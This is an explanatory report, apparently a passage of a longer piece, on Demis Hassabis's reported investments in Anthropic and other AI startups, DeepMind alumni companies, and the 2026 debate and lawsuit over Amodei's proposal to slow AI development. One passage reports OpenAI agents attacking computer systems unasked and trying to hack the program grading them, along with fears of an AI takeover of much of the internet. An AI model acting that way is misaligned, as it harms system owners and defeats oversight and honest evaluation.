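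| Hiverge | The makers of AlphaTensor and FunSearch, which discover algorithms | Finding better algorithms | $40 million | Announced the round in December 2026 |

*Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) describes Emulate's talks, and *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026) covers Metis. Neither company had confirmed a completed round in those reports. Plural, the firm where Ian Hogarth works, was Hiverge's lead investor, according to *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge* (Dina, 2026).

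### Inflection AI and the Microsoft deal

Suleyman started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman. Fortune (2023) named Hassabis among the investors in Inflection's first round, which raised $225 million early that year. His stake in another AI laboratory was therefore public three years before the Anthropic report. When Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023, it became a competitor to Google, which had its own chatbot, Bard. A stake bought in Anthropic in 2021 would also have become a stake in a competitor.

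Inflection raised another $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. Nine months later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their 70 or so colleagues. It did not buy the company. It paid Inflection about $650 million instead, in two parts, which *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, sets out:

- $620 million for a licence to offer Inflection's models, which Inflection could also license to others;
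- about $30 million for Inflection's promise not to take legal action over the hiring.

Inflection used this money and its remaining cash to pay its investors, who received either $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar invested. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the first-round investors were promised the higher rate. If Hassabis invested $100,000 in that round and received the promised payment, he got $150,000 back after about two years. The same investment in Anthropic's Series A would have been worth about $32 million by the IPO.

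Paying investors $1.50 per dollar on the first $225 million and $1.10 on the next $1.3 billion would cost about $1.77 billion, or $1.1 billion more than Microsoft paid. The published figures do not explain how Inflection could cover the difference, since it had raised only $1.5 billion in total and had spent some of it on computing. Some large investors, including Microsoft, may have agreed to different terms.

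The investors did better than they might have, since a company that loses nearly all its staff is often worth very little. But the South China Morning Post called their return modest for a company that had once looked like an AI "rocket ship". Suleyman and his team also received pay and Microsoft shares, which took the deal's likely total cost above $1 billion, according to Fast Company's source.

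The CMA decided that hiring the team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger, which gave it the power to investigate. It then cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. In the same year it found that it could not review Google's partnership with Anthropic. Google had invested far more money in that partnership but had neither hired Anthropic's staff nor taken control of the company.

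### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver spent more than a decade at DeepMind, where he led the reinforcement learning team and helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different actions and learns which ones work by receiving rewards for good results. Developers usually apply the method to a model that has already learned from huge amounts of human writing, a stage called pre-training.

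Silver wants to skip that stage. Ineffable plans to put its models in simulations where they learn from their own experience and from one another, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe the goal as a "superlearner" that would discover everything for itself, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs.

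AlphaGo is the best argument for this approach. It improved by playing millions of games against itself and found tactics that its human examples did not contain. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can easily tell who has won. A system that learns science or engineering in the same way needs a realistic simulation and a reliable measure of success. Ineffable, Silver's company, will have to supply both, and it has acknowledged that it is taking a large risk in pursuit of a large success.

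In April 2026 Ineffable announced a $1.1 billion seed round (a start-up's first fundraising). Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, which valued the company at $5.1 billion including the new money, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). It was the largest seed round in European history.

Forbes found in company filings that Sequoia and others had first invested $11 million when the company was valued at about $55 million, as reported in 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese translation. About a month later, investors put in the $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion before the new money.

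| | First part | Second part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation before the investment | $55 million | $4.0 billion |
| Money invested | $11 million | $1.1 billion |
| Valuation after the investment | $66 million | $5.1 billion |
| Value of $100,000 at the second price | About $6.1 million | $100,000 |

The last row assumes that Ineffable issued no other shares between the two sales. If so, investors paid $1.11 billion for about 35% of the company, an average valuation of $3.2 billion. Forbes explained that companies seldom publish this average, and that employees who join after the announcement may pay closer to the higher price for their share options.

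The Financial Times did not say how much Hassabis invested in Ineffable or at what price. He may have bought in the first part and made a paper gain of about sixtyfold within weeks, or paid the later price and made nothing so far. Silver has said he will give what he makes from the company to charity, according to TechCrunch's *DeepMind’s David Silver just raised $1.1B to build an AI*.

Google also invested in the seed round, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power. Google is therefore both a shareholder in Ineffable and a supplier to it, as it is with Anthropic.

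Hassabis's personal stake in Ineffable is less awkward because Google, his employer, also invested and wanted the company to succeed. The most likely source of conflict is hiring, since an investor in Ineffable gains when the company recruits strong researchers, even if Google loses them. By September, four more former DeepMind researchers had joined Ineffable with the title of "cofounder" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). There is no sign that Hassabis encouraged any of the four to join, and at least one, Wojciech Czarnecki, had already left DeepMind for another start-up.

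### Entrepreneurs First and other investments

Matt Clifford and Alice Bentinck founded Entrepreneurs First in London in 2011. It looks for talented people who want to start a company, introduces them to possible co-founders and invests before they have a team or an idea. UKTN's *Tech startup accelerator Entrepreneur First lands $12.4m* (2017) reported that Hassabis and Suleyman joined its $12.4 million funding round in September 2017. Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman to invest in UK start-up hub* attributed the list of investors to a statement from Entrepreneurs First, so this is the best documented of Hassabis's reported stakes.

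An investor in the incubator indirectly owns a small part of many companies. By 2017 the incubator had helped create more than 100, worth over $1 billion in total. Hassabis would not normally have chosen these companies himself, so this investment is less likely to cause a conflict of interest than shares in one AI laboratory.

The newspaper's list of his investments may be incomplete. PipeSeed, an investor database, also links him to nPlan, which predicts delays in construction projects, and to Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips. Graphcore's chips compete with Google's TPUs, so an investment in it would have been another personal stake in a competitor. PipeSeed also records a second investment in Entrepreneurs First in 2022. But Tech.eu's *Demis Hassabis* records only two investments between 2017 and 2022, fewer than PipeSeed does.

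| Company | Hassabis's connection to the founders | When he invested | When it became public | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrepreneurs First | Clifford is a longtime associate | 2017 | 2017 | The company's statement |
| Inflection AI | Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with him | Early 2022 | By June 2023 | Press reports |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver worked with him for years | Unknown | May 2026 | Financial Times, no source given |
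| Anthropic | The founders had not been his colleagues at DeepMind | Unknown | May 2026 | Financial Times, unnamed sources |

Loyalty to former colleagues could explain Hassabis's investments in Inflection and Ineffable, but not his reported investment in Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

Hassabis's known investments give the report limited support. They show that he was willing to put personal money into an AI laboratory in early 2022, less than a year after Anthropic's Series A, and that such a stake could be public apparently without him losing his job or being forced to sell. They do not establish whether he was offered Anthropic shares or bought any.

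### Why investors back former DeepMind researchers

According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the British research company Zeki Data counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Only a small group has the experience to improve the best models, so an investor who wants to fund a new laboratory has to find founders within that group.

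DeepMind has become a better place to look for start-up founders, partly because more of its researchers want to leave. It hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Former staff told Nolan that they had joined a research laboratory but ended up building products for Google. DeepMind also began reviewing research papers more strictly and delaying some of them by six months. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that an unusual number of people were leaving to start companies and taking friends with them.

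A DeepMind background also helps investors judge a start-up with no product or sales to assess, because they look instead at where the founders worked and what they built. One investor told Forbes that Silver had talked for half an hour on a video call, without slides or a written plan, and had raised more questions than he answered. That investor's firm was not persuaded, but others put in $1.1 billion. Josephine Kant of the UK's Sovereign AI fund, quoted by the British Business Bank, attributed her fund's decision to Silver's record from AlphaGo onwards.

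A famous backer can have a similar effect. Investors with little technical knowledge may assume somebody like Hassabis has examined the research and found it promising. Clifford told the Financial Times that "the availability of capital for his protégés is pretty striking". Forbes describes venture capital firms using their reputations in this way, with companies such as Nvidia and Google taking an investment by Sequoia as a good sign.

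There is little evidence that Hassabis's investments attracted other investors. Ineffable's backers talked about Silver's work, which was well known enough not to need an endorsement. Mistral and Harvey also raised large sums, without any reported investment from Hassabis. He probably helped the start-ups more by building the laboratory where their founders earned their reputations.

Many founders who never worked at DeepMind have also raised large sums. Forbes reported that in May 2026 Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures counted more than 63 "neolabs", young companies that raise enormous amounts for AI research before they have much to sell. Together they had raised about $48 billion. Two of the best known, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, have founders from OpenAI. The coding company Cursor, which is not on the newspaper's list of DeepMind start-ups, raised $2.3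 billion in November 2025.

Part of this money comes from investors who missed OpenAI and Anthropic and don't want to miss the next success. Tom Biegala of Bison Ventures told Fortune (2025) that investors sometimes think "every new AI model company is going to look like OpenAI or Anthropic". Chip and cloud companies have another reason to invest, because a start-up may spend much of the money on their products.

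Inflection's two funding rounds help to separate these causes. Suleyman and his co-founders raised $225 million on their reputations before ChatGPT appeared, and $1.3 billion, almost six times as much, during the boom that followed. Inflection had also released a product by then, so the boom may not account for all of the increase.

A DeepMind background does not seem to guarantee a very large funding round. Hiverge's founders built two of the laboratory's best-known systems but raised $40 million, less than a twentieth of what Silver raised. The cost of the research probably explains part of the difference, since training very large models takes far more chips than searching for algorithms. The boom seems to explain most of the size of the largest rounds, though a founder's record helps explain who gets the money.

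### Discovery Loop and Alphabet's funding of its own leavers

On 5 August 2026, the day Hassabis gave up the chief executive title, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving the company after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan reported that Alphabet was a founding investor and had agreed to supply cloud computing.

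By December the company had raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet took part. The company had 43 staff, or about $28 million raised per person. Its AI agents had run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve its models and computer systems. Dean put the team's productivity per person at ten or more times what its members had seen elsewhere, but did not publish the measurements behind this estimate.

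Alphabet could not make the four founders stay, but as an investor it can still profit from their work. It may also get back part of its investment as payment for computing, as it can with Anthropic and Ineffable. Friendly relations could help if Google later wants to use Discovery Loop's technology or hire its staff.

The policy has drawbacks for Google. Other researchers can see that they might still get Alphabet's money if they leave, which makes leaving less risky. Discovery Loop may also develop methods that help Gemini's competitors, and Alphabet has less control over its research than it had when the founders were employees. Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company has more freedom to make decisions that do not maximise profit.

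More than 200 individuals also invested in the round. Dean named LeCun, whose own company, AMI Labs, competes for similar researchers and money, and John Hennessy, who became chair of Alphabet's board in 2018. Senior people in the field evidently often invest personally in young AI companies, even when the outcome affects their own companies. Unlike Hassabis's reported investment in Anthropic, these investments were announced by the start-up itself within months.

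## Ties and rivalries among the leaders of AI companies

The reported investment would tie Hassabis personally to a rival laboratory, but it is not known to give him any say in how Anthropic is run. His public agreement with Amodei about the dangers of AI is much better documented. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's proposal to slow AI development. Six days later, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Google, Anthropic and two other companies over what they called an illegal agreement.

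### Shares, control and influence

Semafor took the Financial Times report as a sign of "the concentration of power at the top of the AI industry". It put the investment alongside the companies that former DeepMind researchers have founded and Amodei's admiration for Hassabis. These involve different kinds of power. Shares give their owner a claim on profits, control means being able to decide what a company does, and influence means that other people listen. Someone can have one without the others:

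| Person and company | Shares | Control | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis and Anthropic | Reported, but size and present status unknown | None known | Amodei reportedly considers him a role model |
| Amodei and Anthropic | About 240 million before the IPO | Chief executive, director and one of the seven co-founders who share the founders' votes | Speaks for the company in widely read essays |
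| Elon Musk and DeepMind, before 2014 | Early investor | Could not stop its sale to Google | Knew Hassabis personally |
| Musk and OpenAI, 2015 to 2018 | None, because it was a non-profit | Co-chair of the board | Co-founder and major donor |

The report of Hassabis's early investment in Anthropic is evidence that he owned shares, but not that he had power over the company. Nobody has found a decision that Anthropic made differently because of him, which would be needed to show that power.

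Semafor also counted the hatred between Musk and Altman as evidence of a "tight-knit world", calling it a family squabble within a "new AI aristocracy". The leaders certainly know one another, but if both friendship and enmity count as signs of concentrated power, almost any relationship would fit the theory. It matters more whether they act together, and their record on that is mixed.

### Hassabis and Amodei

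Amodei worked at Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind, before he joined OpenAI in 2016, so Hassabis was never his boss. The two men's public statements are a better guide to their relationship than the second-hand remark about a role model.

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a session called "The Day After AGI". Amodei expected AI to match people at most mental work within a year or two, while Hassabis gave it an even chance by the end of the decade. Hassabis said he would prefer a somewhat slower pace so that society could adapt, though this would take coordination. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that competition with China prevented it. He argued that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the pace would depend on competition between himself and Hassabis, which he was confident they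 could work out.

Eight months later, Amodei published a plan for slowing down. Hassabis responded on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Hassabis could have supported the plan even without a stake in Anthropic. He had already called at Davos for a slower pace, and Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest rival, also supported the plan. Hassabis and Amodei are both scientists who have worried about advanced AI for years. That worry could have led Hassabis to invest in Anthropic, in which case the investment would be a result of their shared views rather than the cause.

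### Musk, Altman and the fear of DeepMind

Musk was an early investor in DeepMind and tried and failed to stop Google from buying it, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December with several others, partly in response to DeepMind.

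Emails that came out in Musk's later litigation show that in September 2017 his fellow OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They then objected to Musk's own demands for control of OpenAI, because these might have let him do the same. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose he had donated to support. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and he lost. Jones noted that Hassabis's name came up repeatedly in testimony and court documents, and quoted The Verge's description of Hassabis as living "rent-free" in Musk's head.

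Hassabis never worked for OpenAI, but fear of what he might do helped lead to its founding. He had this influence because he was distrusted, not because he held shares or control. The feud between Musk and Altman also shows that a shared past does little to guarantee good relations. They founded OpenAI together, a much closer tie than an angel investment, and ended up in court.

### Competition for researchers and customers

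The companies hire away each other's best people even though their leaders respect one another. By June 2026 Google had lost John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, to Anthropic. It had also lost Noam Shazeer, whom Nolan described as Gemini's co-lead, to OpenAI. In 2024 Google had reportedly spent about $2.7 billion on a deal with Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, that brought him back.

Such moves hurt the laboratory that loses the researcher, but they also create new ties. Anthropic now employs one of Hassabis's closest scientific collaborators, who will know how DeepMind works and whom to call there. Contacts like this could ease any future negotiations over safety between the laboratories, but they could also make it easier to pass on information that competitors should not share.

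The companies kept releasing competing models after their leaders called for a slower pace. On 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place in the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which Artificial Analysis ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

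These model releases count against the idea that a few friends leading AI companies had quietly agreed to stop competing. They don't mean that Hassabis or Amodei broke a promise, because the companies must have started work on most of the models well before September, and Amodei had not proposed to stop releases.

### What Amodei proposed in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, one of the two reasons Amodei (2026) gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

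The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

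He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to check that each side was keeping to it.

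The second step raises legal problems because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

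Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

The leaders were also under pressure from their own staff, so the idea of a slowdown did not begin as a private understanding among chief executives. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives",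 according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### When trust between leaders is enough

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers, so it will want some confidence that its rivals will slow down too. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| Its own choice | If the other slows | If the other races |
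| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 10 | 2 |
| Race | 8 | 6 |

If the laboratory thinks the other will slow with probability *p*, slowing is the better choice when:

10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 6(1 − p)

Slowing is the better choice when *p*, the chance that a rival keeps its word, is more than two thirds. A leader who puts that chance at 50% should race, while one who puts it at 80% should slow. Personal trust could therefore determine which they choose, and a phone call between Hassabis and Amodei might be more effective than a regulation.

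But racing ahead while the other laboratory waits might be worth 12 instead of 8, because the winner could take most of the market. Racing is then more profitable whatever the other laboratory does, even if the two trust each other. They would need something that makes cheating less profitable, such as inspections backed by fines.

Owning part of the rival also changes the calculation, because the owner bears some of the rival's loss. In the second version of the example, the laboratory is better off keeping the agreement only if it puts a weight of more than 0.25 on the rival's results. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would not be enough. But the hypothetical executive described earlier, whose small personal stake raised the weight to 0.634, would want to keep the agreement even though Alphabet's other shareholders would profit from breaking it.

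A personal stake could therefore help safety precisely because it conflicts with the employer's interests, though for Hassabis this remains hypothetical.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the suit on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow their progress, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying users across the country.

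They argue that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three men endorsed it. They also cite the July staff statement. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object to the "shortcut" of rivals agreeing among themselves.

US antitrust law requires an agreement, so similar opinions or behavior among competitors are not enough. The law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The defendants can argue that the four men were debating a policy proposal, most of which depended on government help. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption is more useful to the plaintiffs, although he may only have meant safety work that OpenAI could do alone.

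By September Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, so a favourable post from him was not obviously a commitment by Google. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that Pichai or Kavukcuoglu had changed Gemini's schedule because of it, but the autumn's releases make that look unlikely.

Huamani's account of the complaint does not mention Google's holding in Anthropic or Hassabis's reported stake. Either could matter later. Google loses less from a truce with a company it partly owns, and courts consider whether companies had a motive to coordinate, although a motive would not prove an agreement.

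The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, was at an early stage as of 3 October. The court had not certified a class, which it must do before the four plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

### Who should set the pace

The lawsuit's lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also fears AI, and said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety. Many of Amodei's critics likewise agree with him about the danger but do not want the people who run the laboratories to decide what to do about it.

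Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a summary of his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. He also objected to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, while an evaluator without that backing can only report what it finds.

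People in or close to both parties oppose the proposed waiver. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), and proposed their own structure for safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership.

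President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he announced a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Pichai among the executives who met him. Pichai, not Hassabis, represented Google.

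The group that met at the White House was also small. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president's presence gave the agreement more public standing than a conversation between two scientists at Davos, but because it is voluntary, the companies are left to enforce it themselves.

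Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and provide for pacing the whole field. Such a law would apply to rivals who distrust one another, and elected politicians would have to defend it.

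Anthropic is acting alone, which even the subscribers suing it say is legal. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much restraint a company will accept when it cannot count on its competitors to do the same.

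Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay and closed roughly 16% higher than the day before. Other news may have contributed, but shareholders evidently do not always lose money when Anthropic promises to slow down a little.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

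The case for personal ties is strongest at the start of such efforts. Leaders who trust each other can admit to dangerous incidents, compare safety methods and say publicly that they would welcome limits, as Hassabis did. Ties do much less to make anyone keep a promise that requires sacrifice, and they give the public no way to object to its terms. If Lifland is right that any lasting slowdown has to include China, Hassabis and Amodei could not arrange one between themselves even if everyone were willing to let them.
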